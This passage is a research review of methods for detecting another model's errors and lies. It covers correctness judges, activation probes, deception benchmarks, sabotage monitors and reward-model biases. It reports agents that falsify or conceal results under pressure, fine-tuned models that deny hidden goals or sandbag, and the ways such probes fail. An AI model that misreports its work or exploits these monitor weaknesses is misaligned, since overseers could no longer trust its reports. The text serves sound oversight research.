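If a judge doesn't need to be the generator, it can learn from many generators at once. Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the records of eight models and call the result a general correctness model. It receives the question, the answer and the generator's name, and is asked whether the answer is correct. Its score is the probability it gives to "yes", so the score comes from the trained model's output rather than from a probe on frozen activations.

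On MMLU, the general judge beat judges trained on a single generator for all eight models, with an average AUROC of 0.866 compared with 0.825. It also predicted Qwen3-8B's errors better than a Qwen3-8B trained only on its own record, at 0.867 compared with 0.835. The comparison isn't entirely even, because the general judge had eight times as much training data as each of the others. But access to that extra data is also the practical benefit of outside judging, since one generator's record can help predict another's errors.

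In a further experiment on answers by Llama-3.1-8B, the judge scored 0.781 with only the question, 0.852 when it also had the letter of the chosen option, and 0.890 with the full written response. Knowing which questions tend to be hard therefore accounts for most of the judge's performance above chance. Checking the chosen option adds 0.071, and the wording and reasoning around it add another 0.038. That last gain might come from phrases such as "I think", which can give a reader evidence about the generator's state.

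The generator's identity mattered little. Removing its name from the version that had only the option's letter lowered the AUROC from 0.852 to 0.847. The general judge also scored 0.876 on Phi-3-mini, a model absent from its training data, compared with 0.853 for a judge trained only on Phi-3-mini's answers. On new questions from TriviaQA, the judge trained on MMLU ranked answers as well as one trained on TriviaQA, but its probability estimates were much less accurate until the researchers adjusted them with 5% of the new data.

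These experiments used ordinary question sets, so the agreement problem could still hide a small amount of privileged knowledge, but they show that such knowledge makes little difference to a judge's overall performance on such questions. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found the same pattern for a related skill, predicting how a model's behaviour would change if its input were different. Qwen3-8B learned to predict Llama-3.1-8B as well as Llama-3.1-8B learned to predict itself, and the same was true with the models swapped.

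*External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) reports a similar result for finding where an unsupported claim begins in a text. Probes on outside readers did at least as well as probes on the generator, SmolLM2. But most of those readers were more capable than SmolLM2, so the result may again reflect their better knowledge.

### Activations against the visible text

Outside readers could match a generator's own probes because most of what the probes can read from the activations is also visible in the text. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) tested this on Ouro-RLTT, a small model that runs the same 48 layers four times for each token. The model worked through logic problems in writing, and Kirin recorded its activations over the first 48 tokens, using only responses that had not stated an answer by then.

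A linear probe on these activations predicted whether the eventual answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with only 0.515 for the probabilities the model gave to its own tokens. But DeBERTa, a separate language model that Kirin fine-tuned to read the same question and 48 tokens, scored 0.770. A simple classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.641. How useful the activations appear therefore depends heavily on how good the outside reader is.

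The match with DeBERTa also depended on the labels. Some responses contained more than one final answer, and Kirin originally based the labels on the last one. When the labels were based on the first one instead, DeBERTa fell to 0.523 while the probe scored 0.777. These figures are uncertain because the original test had only 45 wrong answers.

Kirin then generated 1,164 new problems and used the first final answer throughout. This time, token probabilities combined with simple facts about the problem, such as proof length, scored 0.681, and the activations alone scored 0.683. Combining all three scored 0.734, but the gain of about 0.05 was too uncertain to rule out zero.

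To remove the effect of difficulty, Kirin also compared right and wrong responses to the same problem. The probe gave the right one a higher score in 74% of 73 pairs, so it had learned something besides which problems are hard. DeBERTa did so in 72% of pairs and the word-frequency classifier in 75%. Much of this signal seems to come from wrong responses that are about to state an answer too early, since the probe did little better than chance when the right response stated its answer first. The same test was inconclusive on school arithmetic.

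Other studies find modest gains from activations. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal*, a probe on the generator's activations was 2.4 percentage points more accurate at predicting correctness than the best prompt-based method, but this difference was within the variation between test folds. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) has a more favourable result for written reasoning. Its probe had an AUROC of 0.81 for both the 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter models, compared with 0.78 and 0.77 for a text-based method. Combining the two also improved on the text-based method alone. The activations probably added information in that study, though Kirin's results suggest that a stronger reader of the text could narrow the gap.

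*Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) finds that a generator's activations are less useful for detecting hallucinations than 33 measurements available from outside the model, and concludes that the generator doesn't "know" when it is making something up. A probe's poor performance isn't enough to support that conclusion.

### What closed access withholds

The makers of a closed system can withhold the probabilities a generator gives to its own tokens as well as its activations, and the probabilities may be the more useful signal. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, compared the two on 500 TriviaQA questions answered by seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters. For all five models with at least 410 million parameters, average confidence in the answer's tokens predicted errors better than a linear probe on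 the same model's activations. For Qwen2.5-7B, confidence had an AUROC of 0.752 and the probe 0.671. The gap was largest for Pythia-6.9B, at 0.157 according to the paper's text but 0.101 according to the scores in its results table (0.761 and 0.660).

The comparison favours confidence in some ways. Confidence covers the whole answer, while the probe used one position at a time, from just before the answer to its first few tokens. Five hundred questions is also a small set for training a probe on thousands of numbers. Roy and colleagues note that a probe can raise a warning before the model writes anything, which confidence in the finished answer can't do. But an outside reader can also read the question before the model answers, and in Ashuach and colleagues' experiment it usually predicted errors about as well.

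A model's activations can contain information that the model has learned but leaves out of its written answer. In *Revealing economic facts* (2025), a linear model trained on a few dozen labelled examples often estimated economic statistics more accurately from a language model's activations than the language model did in its written answer. This doesn't show that the information was privileged, because the comparison was with the model's own answer, not with another model's activations.

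Publishing token probabilities alone could give outsiders a useful signal without exposing a system's activations. Replaying the text through a proxy model doesn't fully substitute for those probabilities. In the GPT-3 biographies, GPT-3's own average surprise identified false sentences better than the uncorrected surprise of any proxy.

A generator's confidence isn't dependable either. OLMo-7B's entropy barely predicted its errors on MMLU, and Kadavath and colleagues warn that models trained further for a specific purpose may have less reliable confidence than those they tested. Asking the generator to judge its own answer can also fail. When Llama3-70B was asked whether its own MMLU answers were correct, the probability it gave to "yes" had an AUROC of 0.584. Xiao and colleagues' general judge, with about a ninth as many parameters and no access to Llama's internals, scored 0.849 on Llama's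 answers.

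## Can a reader's activations show that another model is lying?

A lie detector has to distinguish lies from honest mistakes, which a detector of wrong answers doesn't need to do. Whether an outside model can make that distinction depends on what counts as a lie.

Suppose an AI agent tells a customer, "I have sent your refund." The statement is false if no refund went out, and it contradicts the transcript if the transcript contains an error message from the payment system. Whether it is a lie depends on what the agent believes. If the payment system wrongly reported success, the statement is false, but it agrees with the transcript and the agent has no reason to doubt it. A lie can even be true. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger, 2025) gives the example of someone who writes that the Earth revolves around the Sun, without believing it, to appear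 well informed.

A model reading another model's output can check a statement against what it learned in training and any record in its input, but it can only infer from the text what the other model believes.

The transcript often makes a model's belief fairly clear. For example, an agent that has just received an error message presumably knows about it. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides knowing falsehoods into two groups. A contextual falsehood contradicts clear evidence earlier in the transcript. For an introspective falsehood, researchers need evidence from outside the transcript to establish what the model believes, such as knowledge of its training or its answer to the same question when it isn't under pressure.

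### Checking an agent's report against its record

Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of an outside reader in *AgentDecept*. They gave nine models everyday tasks in simulated versions of apps such as Gmail, Amazon and Spotify, and added pressures that might lead an agent to misreport its work. The 477 variants cover six kinds of pressure, including orders from an apparent authority, threats to the agent's future and broken tools. In one task, the agent has to forward a return label to the user's friend, but the attachment is unreadable. One agent told the user about the problem, while another wrote its own text file, gave it the original filename, and reported that it had sent the printable label. The second agent scored higher on task completion.

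Gemini 3.8 Flash judged each run three times, using the tool results as evidence. It looked for three types of deception:

- falsification, an explicit claim that the record contradicts
- concealment, leaving out an important fact the agent had already seen
- equivocation, evasive wording about a problem the agent had already seen

Failures that a model reported honestly did not count as deception. The share of runs judged deceptive ranged from zero for Claude Opus 5 to 25% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 414 deceptive runs with an agreed type, 343 were falsification, 69 were concealment and 2 were equivocation.

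The researchers then replayed complete runs, including the tool results, through the open-weight model GLM-4.7-Flash. They trained a separate linear probe for each type of deception on activations from layer 27. The probes scored every token the agent wrote, and the highest token score became the run's score. Because real examples of concealment and equivocation were scarce, the training data also included dialogues that Gemini 3.8 Flash generated from 12 templates.

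The table shows results on real runs by Gemini models. The last three columns give the share of deceptive runs caught at different false-positive rates.

| Detector | Deceptive / other runs | AUROC | At 1% | At 2% | At 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsification probe | 37 / 295 | 0.979 | 18.9% | 56.8% | 100% |
| Any of the three probes | 39 / 293 | 0.943 | 17.9% | 35.9% | 74.4% |

The probe has an excellent AUROC of 0.979, but the number of lies it catches depends heavily on the threshold. Allowing a 2% false-positive rate instead of 1% triples the number of falsifications caught, from 7 to 21 of the 37. These false-positive rates are for single neutral turns, and runs average 16 turns, so the share of honest runs with a false alarm would be higher.

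The experiment provides almost no evidence about concealment and equivocation, because only two of the 39 deceptive runs involved no falsification. Adding probes for concealment and equivocation to the falsification probe reduced the number of runs caught at the 5% false-alarm rate from 37 to 29, apparently because the extra probes used up part of the allowance for false alarms without finding much. Concealment may also be harder to detect in principle, because a report can leave something out without any individual token being false. In one Spotify task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 added songs as requested but abandoned the removals after a notice threatened its future eligibility. Its report was accurate but mentioned only the additions.

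Another reason for caution is that the researchers don't describe how they divided the runs between training and testing. The 477 variants come from only 257 original tasks, so closely related runs could have ended up in both sets. They also don't compare the probes with a classifier that reads only the text. Such a classifier might do just as well by noticing an error message followed by a claim of success.

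The labels also came from a model that read the transcripts, Gemini 3.8 Flash. The probe learned to reproduce that model's verdicts, so the results can show at most that it imitates the judge, including its mistakes, with less compute. Gemini 3.8 Flash also wrote the synthetic training dialogues, and the test runs came from the same model family.

Still, the falsification result suggests that an open-weight reader's activations can reflect a conflict between a closed model's report and its record. Detecting this conflict is similar to finding unsupported claims, with tool results in place of a news article. It doesn't require information about what Gemini believed, and Zhang, Yan and colleagues say that their labels concern observable reporting, not intent.

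### When the same denial is honest from one model and a lie from another

Hollinsworth and colleagues built a test in which an outside reader can't tell which of two models is lying. Both models were versions of Qwen3.6-27B, each fine-tuned to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. When asked about a goal that only one of them had, both denied having it. With the models' written reasoning removed, the transcripts of the true and false denials had the same structure.

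A probe on the models' own activations separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995. An outside reader would compute the same activations for a lie and an honest denial with identical transcripts, so a probe on the reader's activations would have an AUROC of 0.5.

The researchers tested eight models with hidden goals, comparing each model's false denials of its own goal with its honest denials of goals it didn't have. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five models. It was 0.81 and 0.83 for two models that hide a belief about the user's gender, and 0.63 for one that deliberately underperforms at mathematics.

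Token probabilities worked about as well as activations for detecting lies. The researchers asked each model whether it had responded truthfully, then compared the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying the lie. The median AUROC was 0.913 for this score and 0.908 for the probe. So a company that published its model's token probabilities might give outsiders much of the same signal without sharing any activations.

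Even with full access to a model, a probe can miss a hidden goal. One of the eight models steers business customers towards a fictional cloud provider, but behaves normally when its instructions say the user has a free account. It denies the goal to both kinds of user. The probe caught 94% of the denials to business customers at a false-positive rate of 2%, but only 2% of those to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the persona the model adopts for free users doesn't believe it has the goal, in which case the denial wouldn't be a lie by their definition. They explain the probe's failure on the mathematics model similarly. The probe's AUROC on that model rose to 0.93 once the conversation contained an example of the hidden behaviour.

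The researchers describe two further tests as impossible for text-only monitors, but an outside model has a better chance on these. One uses false answers by Chinese models to politically sensitive questions. Claude Haiku 4.5, which didn't share the censorship, labelled these answers by reading them, so an outside model with the right knowledge can recognise the falsehoods. The test is impossible only for an overseer whose models all repeat the same claims, which is the situation the researchers had in mind. In the other test, a hint pushes a model to change an answer it had consistently given to a multiple-choice question. A reader that knows the correct answer would often recognise that the new one is wrong, without access to the model's beliefs.

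### The same transcripts, read from inside and outside

A more direct comparison is to give the same transcripts to the model that lied and to a different model. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) does this with Liars' Bench (Kretschmar and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 72,863 lies and honest answers by four open-weight models, in seven datasets. A response counts as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says when there is no pressure to lie.

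One of the datasets, Gender-Secret, comes from a version of Llama-3.3-70B fine-tuned to know the user's gender and deny knowing it. Al Zami and colleagues looked for a direction in the model's activations that might reveal hidden knowledge. They had Claude Opus write 60 questions the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. After every question, they inserted the same reply denying knowledge of the answer. They then computed the direction by subtracting the average activations for the unanswerable questions from the average for the answerable ones.

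On Gender-Secret, this method had an AUROC of 0.861 when the fine-tuned model read its own transcripts, but 0.629 when the original Llama read them. Most of the signal disappeared even though the original Llama is about as similar to the liar as an outside reader could be. In another dataset, Soft-Trigger, the fine-tuned models answer falsely when a trigger appears in the conversation. The two Llama versions scored 0.943 and 0.940 on their own transcripts, and the original Llama did almost as well, scoring 0.937 on both sets. Detecting these lies didn't require information about the liar's internal state, because the trigger was visible in the text.

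The Gender-Secret result is weaker than it looks. Al Zami and colleagues also scored the fine-tuned model's activations along 1,000 random directions, and the best one reached at least 0.824, so chance alone could nearly produce the reported 0.861. The lies and honest answers also cover different topics. And the method failed on Mistral's version of Gender-Secret, scoring 0.440 with the fine-tuned model's own activations and 0.497 with the reader's.

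Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, provide another comparison, apparently by accident. They tested probes on Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, one of the benchmark's four models, and on Gemma-2-27B, which isn't one of them. Gemma-2 was therefore presumably reading other models' answers, although the researchers don't discuss this. To estimate the most a probe could find, they followed each answer with the question "Was your last response deceptive?" and the reply "No". They trained a probe on half of each dataset and tested it on the other half. These are the AUROCs, from about two-thirds of the way through each model, on three datasets for which the benchmark includes Mistral's answers:

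| Dataset | The lie | Mistral as reader | Gemma-2 as reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender Secret | Denies knowing the user's gender | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| Harm-Pressure Choice | Picks a wrong answer to a hazardous question | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Harm-Pressure Knowledge Report | Denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question | 0.95 | 0.79 |

The gaps are large and consistent, but the two readers also differ in ability and may not have read exactly the same transcripts. Gemma-2 still does better than chance on all three. Its probe was trained on examples from the same dataset, so it could have learned which topics and phrases tend to accompany a lie.

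### How much can wording reveal?

Wording can make a lie detector look much better, or much worse, than it is. In Harm-Pressure Knowledge Report, 125 of Llama's 139 lies deny knowing the answer, while only 135 of its 2,000 honest answers do. Al Zami and colleagues calculate that a rule that flags every such denial has an AUROC of 0.916, without using any activations.

The benchmark's standard probe scored 0.12 on this dataset, so it usually rated the honest answers as more deceptive than the lies. Moustafa and colleagues found the same reversal on Mistral, with AUROCs of 0.12 to 0.19 for the ordinary probes at both depths. They conclude that a model represents an invented claim and a false denial of dangerous knowledge in opposite ways. The reversal could be explained more simply by the wording of the answers, since a probe that had only learned to give "I don't know" a low deception score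 would have an AUROC of about 0.08.

To remove this cue, Al Zami and colleagues selected 190 Llama answers that all read "I do not know the answer." Of these, 78 were lies. Their method had an AUROC of 0.793, compared with 0.779 for an ordinary supervised probe and 0.733 for random directions.

Even this test doesn't isolate hidden knowledge, because the identical replies follow different questions. A reader could also beat chance by predicting which questions a 70-billion-parameter model can answer. An outside reader could plausibly do this, since probes on one model's activations can often predict which questions another model will get right. Only cases like the paired denials about a hidden goal, where the question is also the same, rule out this explanation.

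Research on human writing gives little reason to expect lies to have a reliable style. Velutharambath and colleagues asked people to write arguments for given statements and to report what they believed. They labelled an argument deceptive if it contradicted the writer's belief, whether or not the statement was true. Earlier research had associated lying with cues such as vaguer wording, fewer details and fewer uses of "I". In these arguments, the cues had negligible correlations with deception in both German and English.

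Classifiers and language models also performed close to chance on these arguments, although some did well on older collections of human lies. The language models labelled most of the arguments honest, and their explanations suggest that they relied on whether the claims were factually correct. Velutharambath and colleagues believe that earlier successes came mainly from quirks in how researchers had collected the lies.

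The writers in this study had little at stake, and the lies of a model fine-tuned to deny one particular fact may follow more regular patterns than a person's. But the results are a good reason to distrust a detector's high score on a single collection of lies, whether it uses words or activations.

### What a model's own activations add

Losing access to a model's activations would matter less if text alone were enough to catch most lies. Parrack and colleagues (2025) tested monitors with and without a deception probe to examine the "black-to-white" boost, the improvement from adding internal signals to a text-only monitor. According to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026), they also found that such probes often flag fiction and role-play as deceptive.

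More recent comparisons point in different directions:

| Study | Test | Metric | Text only | With the model's internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hollinsworth and colleagues | Sabotage in SHADE-Arena | AUROC | 0.977 | 0.987 |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues | Sabotage in BashArena | AUROC | 0.976 | 0.980 |
| EleutherAI | Lie-detection contest | AUROC | 0.926 | 0.945 |
| Cooney and colleagues | Lies instilled by fine-tuning | Balanced accuracy | 0.82 | 0.65 |

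In the two sabotage tests, an agent received an ordinary task and, in some runs, instructions for a hidden harmful one. After each action, Hollinsworth and colleagues inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They measured the probe's score for the replies "Yes" and "No" and used the difference. The probe's AUROC was only slightly higher than the best text monitor's, but its advantage was larger when false alarms had to be rare. With Qwen3.5-397B as the agent and a false-positive rate of 1%, the share of steps flagged after sabotage began was 25 to 28 percentage points higher for the best probe than for the monitor Kimi K3.

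Part of that advantage may come from the system prompt, the instructions the agent receives before a task. The monitors read the agent's actions but not this prompt, while the agent's own activations can reflect everything it read, including the order to carry out the hidden task. An outside reader wouldn't see the prompt either. Access to the instructions can't explain the whole result, because the actions an agent took before it began the sabotage counted as good cases. The probe therefore had to recognise when the agent acted on the instructions, as well as whether it had received them.

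EleutherAI's *aletheia retrospective* describes a method used by one of the leading teams in Aletheia's Quest, a contest held in July 2026. The team relied on a small outside model, Qwen3.5-9B, as a judge. The judge first answered the user's question without seeing the suspect model's reply. It then listed the reply's factual claims and judged whether the reply was deceptive. This method reached an average AUROC of 0.926. Adding the suspect's judgement of its own transcript and an occasional signal from a probe raised the average to 0.945. The contest's three baseline probes averaged 0.565 to 0.644.

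The team used the judge's knowledge as a stand-in for the suspect's. If the judge knows that a claim is false, the suspect probably knows too and is lying. This works for common facts, which made up much of the contest. But it would wrongly label an honestly mistaken model as lying, and it can't help with facts that only the suspect knows. EleutherAI also doubts that a judge weaker than the suspect could detect lies about judgement calls or new research.

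The last row of the table shows probes on a model's own activations scoring lower than a text monitor. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) fine-tuned 13 models to hide a belief or behaviour. When prompts instructed models to lie, two activation probes and a method based on token probabilities had median balanced accuracies of 0.81 to 0.85. On the lies instilled by fine-tuning, these fell to between 0.50 and 0.65, while GPT-5.5 Pro, acting as a judge, scored 0.82.

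But this judge could read the models' written reasoning, where they often stated the hidden belief outright. The researchers had also discarded lies whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief, and they acknowledge that this favours the judge. An outside reader could also benefit from seeing the reasoning, but the makers of closed models may not provide it.

The selection was meant to solve a more basic problem, which is that a model fine-tuned to deny something might come to believe the denial, or might repeat it without any belief either way. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of models trained to lie and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. Researchers can verify a belief only if they can detect it, so a test with verified labels leaves out any lie that no available method can reveal.

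Seven of the eight hidden-goal models in *Telling FIBS* come from this research, and the newer probes did much better on them. Their much larger training set is probably one reason. The metric is another, because balanced accuracy depends on the threshold, and the thresholds transferred poorly. The better of the two earlier probes had an AUROC of 0.75 on the fine-tuned models but a balanced accuracy of 0.65. Cooney and colleagues also found an error in how the code for an influential 2025 probe calibrated its threshold. Correcting it reduced the share of lies caught at a 1% false-positive rate from at least 96% to 73.2%.

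### Training on lies that another model told

Most deception probes are trained on text that the probed model didn't write, which researchers call off-policy data. A typical method has a model read the same factual statement twice without generating any text, once with instructions to be honest and once with instructions to be deceptive, and trains a probe to tell the two cases apart. According to Al Zami and colleagues, a 2026 study by Kirch and colleagues found that probes perform worse when trained on off-policy data.

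*Telling FIBS* suggests that a large, varied training set can overcome much of this problem. Its dataset has 163,016 transcripts in 28 groups, and almost none of the models that Hollinsworth and colleagues probed had produced any of them. About three-quarters of the transcripts are existing conversations followed by a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a reply that is either true or false. The probes still worked on sabotage that the agents carried out themselves, and they kept improving as the training set grew from 3,000 examples to about 153,000.

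An outside reader never judges its own text, so off-policy training matches the way people would use it. But the generator can change between training and use. A probe trained on one company's models may learn how those models phrase a false report, then fail on another company's models. The *AgentDecept* results don't show whether this happens, because they cover only Gemini's runs.

Training on a model's own lies doesn't guarantee success either. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 examples in 12 settings and fine-tuned Gemma-3 models to recognise their own lies. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie in the training data, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other types. Detectors generalised best between settings that looked alike. For example, training on one kind of false claim of inability helped with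 deliberately bad chess moves, but training on factual lies didn't help with role-play.

The same researchers found that models were better at recognising lies when asked about "the AI in this conversation" than when asked "Did you lie?", possibly because some of the models stayed in character. This is modest evidence in favour of outside judges, but it comes from the models' written verdicts, not their activations.

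### No single probe for every kind of lie

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma-2-9B, varying the instructions, training facts, layer and choice of tokens. The wording of the honest and deceptive instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance. Across ten deception datasets, a standard probe had an average AUROC of 0.689, and the best single probe they could select in advance scored 0.721. Choosing a different probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797.

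That last figure overestimates real performance because the researchers chose each probe after seeing its score on the test data. Picking the highest of many scores would raise the average even if the probes differed only by chance. But some differences are too large to dismiss easily. On questions where models contradict known facts under pressure, the standard probe scored 0.374, while one trained with instructions about dishonesty under pressure scored 0.697.

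A single model may also encode deception in many separate directions in its activations. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) repeatedly trained a linear probe, removed its direction from the activations, and trained another. They found about 20 directions that encode deception in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and nearly 100 in a 14-billion-parameter one. Some could represent different kinds of deception, while others might represent features of the text that happen to accompany it.

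Combining types of lie in the training data doesn't always help. Moustafa and colleagues trained probes on examples of fabrication, omission, exaggeration or all three. Which worked best depended on the dataset and the layer, but it was never the full mixture. But they used only 1,000 examples, which may be too few to learn what the types have in common. *Telling FIBS* used a much larger and more varied training set, and its probes generalized well, but Hollinsworth and colleagues used them only on models reading their own transcripts. Running the same training data through an outside reader would show how much of that success depends on the liar's own activations.

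## What do reward models show about judging another model's text?

AI developers already widely use one model's internals to judge another model's text. When training a chatbot, they often have a second model, called the reward model, score its answers, and then adjust the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model usually computes the score from its activations instead of writing a verdict, so research on reward models is also research on what one model's internals can detect in another model's text.

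### From a final activation to a score

A standard reward model is a language model with a different last step. An ordinary model turns its final activation vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary. A reward model turns it into a single number:

r = w · h

Here h is the activation vector at the last token of the question and answer, and w is a learned list of weights.

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, describe the usual training method. Each example consists of a question and two answers, one of which a person or an automatic check has marked as better. The Bradley-Terry model converts the two rewards into a probability that the marked answer is the better one:

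P(chosen beats rejected) = exp(r_chosen) / (exp(r_chosen) + exp(r_rejected))

Training then minimises

loss = log(1 + exp(r_rejected − r_chosen))

For example, suppose each vector has only two numbers, with w = (2, −1), and h = (0.9, 0.6) for the answer "1941" and (0.5, 0.6) for "1942". The rewards are 1.2 and 0.4, so the probability that "1941" is better is 0.69 and the loss is 0.37. If "1942" had been labelled better, the loss would be 1.17, and training would change the model more.

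The second number is the same in each vector, so it has no effect on the comparison. Anything else that depends only on the question cancels out in the same way. Knowing which questions are hard therefore doesn't help here, though it can help a probe trained on single answers. But adding the same amount to both rewards leaves the loss unchanged, so a reward of 1.2 on one question may not mean the same as 1.2 on another.

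The difference between the two rewards is w · (h_chosen − h_rejected). Training only w, with the reader frozen, would produce a linear probe on the difference between two activation vectors. Ordinary reward-model training also adjusts the layers below, so h changes too. Unlike a frozen probe, a reward model therefore tests what the reader can learn to represent rather than what it already represents.

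In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) stored the final activations of a frozen 8-billion-parameter model and trained only a new output network, which produces a range of possible rewards instead of one number. They predicted a range because people disagree about which answers are better. On one well-known dataset, annotators agreed only about 63% of the time. The resulting model matched or beat comparable reward models on five benchmarks. But the frozen model came from an existing reward model, so the experiment doesn't show that an ordinary language model's activations would have been enough.

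### Scoring a solution step by step

An outcome reward model gives a whole solution one score, based on its final answer. A process reward model scores each step, which matters because a solution can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. In *ProcessBench* (2024), a benchmark of 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems, 3.5% of the solutions with a correct final answer for the easiest set of problems contained a faulty step, as did 51.8% of those for the hardest set.

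Step scores also make a single mistake stand out in a long answer. According to *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026), researchers usually combine the scores by taking their product or minimum. For steps that score 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9, the product is about 0.15 and the minimum is 0.2.

The benchmark tests whether a model can find the first mistake in a faulty solution and recognise when a solution has none. A model's F1 score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on these two tasks. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) compares process reward models with F1 scores from 26.6 to 75.8. The six that scored above 60 all write an analysis of each step before giving a verdict, so they are closer to a written judge than to a probe. The best of the others scored 56.5. The comparison may exaggerate this gap because it leaves out a strong model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. On a second benchmark, that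 model scored 65.5, close to the 66.8 and 67.4 of two models that write an analysis.

General-purpose models can be better still. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, scored 87.9 when researchers simply asked it to find the mistake.

Part of the difficulty is that a model's activations at one step can't reflect later steps, so a detour that the solution later corrects may look like an error. When Zhang, Jiao and colleagues withheld the later steps, their judge misplaced the first error in 37.6% of cases. Including the later steps reduced this to 15.7%.

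### The reward implied by two likelihoods

A reward can also come from token probabilities, without a new output layer. Developers often train a model to maximise its reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is usually the model as it was before this training. The penalty is β times the KL divergence, a measure of how much the two models' probabilities differ. For a question x and an answer y, the best possible trained model π has the probabilities

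π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β · log Z(x)

The last term depends only on the question, so it cancels in a comparison of two answers to the same question. Direct preference optimization (DPO) puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry loss and trains the language model without a separate reward model. Afterwards, the ratio of the two models' probabilities serves as a reward for any text, including text that neither model wrote.

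Suppose the reference model gives "1941" a probability of 0.6 and "1942" a probability of 0.3, while the trained model gives them 0.8 and 0.1. With β at 1, the implied rewards are 0.29 and −1.10, apart from the shared term. The difference of 1.39 means an 80% chance that "1941" is the better answer.

The ratio partly solves the problem that odd wording causes for perplexity. Both models would give "the penultimate month of 1941 plus one" a tiny probability, and taking the ratio cancels much of the wording's effect. The logarithm of a text's probability is a sum over its tokens, so the implied reward can also be split into a score for each step.

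### What reward models detect

Malik and colleagues' benchmark is a good test of outside readers because its answers come mostly from 20 language models. For each question in most categories, the reward model must give its highest score to the one correct answer out of four, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The table compares two reward models with two general-purpose models from 2025 that judged the answers in writing.

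| Judge | Facts | Mathematics | Precise instructions | Staying on topic | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.6 | 77.6 | 66.3 | 98.4 | 96.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 74.3 | 61.7 | 44.4 | 90.7 | 89.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, in writing | 75.5 | 89.8 | 61.9 | 80.5 | 88.1 |
| Claude Opus 4, in writing | 82.7 | 74.9 | 41.9 | 86.2 | 89.5 |

The Skywork model has only 8 billion parameters, yet it beats both general-purpose models at recognising factual errors. This is encouraging for small readers, but the errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, because some of the wrong answers came from models told to make subtle factual mistakes, and the benchmark keeps only answers whose accuracy two language models agreed on.

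Reasoning is harder for the reward models. Gemini 2.5 Pro beats the Skywork model by 12 points on mathematics, where a judge that writes can work through the problem. The reward models also do surprisingly poorly on precise instructions, such as avoiding the letter "u". A short program can check these requirements, but the best reward model in the table still chooses wrongly a third of the time.

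A reward model's score on Malik and colleagues' benchmark predicts how useful it is for choosing between answers. They had one model write 16 answers to each question in seven other benchmarks, then had 113 reward models each pick the best one. A reward model's average score on their benchmark correlated at 0.87 with the quality of its choices. Of the benchmark's six categories, factual accuracy had the strongest correlation.

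### Length, hedging and agreement with the user

A reward model can do well on a benchmark and still respond to features unrelated to quality. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested this on five reward models, including the Skywork model in the table, which led the benchmark's public rankings at the time.

One test for length bias used three sets of solutions to school arithmetic problems: wrong ones averaging 184 words, correct ones averaging 171, and longer versions of the correct ones averaging 477. An older reward model, based on DeBERTa, did no better than chance when both solutions were short but usually preferred a long correct solution to a short wrong one, so its apparent skill came from length. Several newer models had the opposite bias and chose the wrong solution more often when the correct one was long. Their developers had selected training data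 to remove the preference for long answers, and seem to have overcorrected.

All five models also penalised uncertainty. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6%. When an answer was wrong, the models scored it higher without the hedge. Training with these rewards could therefore discourage phrases such as "I think" and make errors harder for an outside reader to detect.

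Reward models also sometimes favoured agreement with the user over correctness. Fein and colleagues took questions that each reward model could answer correctly and added a suggestion from the user. When the suggestion was wrong, the models still preferred it between 24% and 63% of the time, and the top-ranked Skywork model did so 31% of the time. So a model that can answer a question correctly can still give a wrong answer the higher score.

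The rewards also depended slightly on which language model's writing an answer resembled. The researchers measured how probable each answer was under one language model compared with several others. The correlation between this measure and reward averaged only about 0.1, but for some language models it was between 0.2 and 0.4, either positive or negative. Detectors of machine-written text use this kind of information, but here it interferes with judging quality.

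Some of these biases are fairly easy to reduce. To find a direction for hedging, the researchers subtracted the average activation for plain answers from the average for hedged ones and scaled the result to a length of 1. Calling this direction p, they replaced each final activation h with

h − (p · h) p

which removes the part of h that lies along p. The method reduced the biases for length, hedging and the position of an answer in a list, and it lowered average accuracy on *RewardBench 2* by less than a point. It didn't fix agreement with the user, because reducing the preference for wrong suggestions also reduced the preference for right ones.

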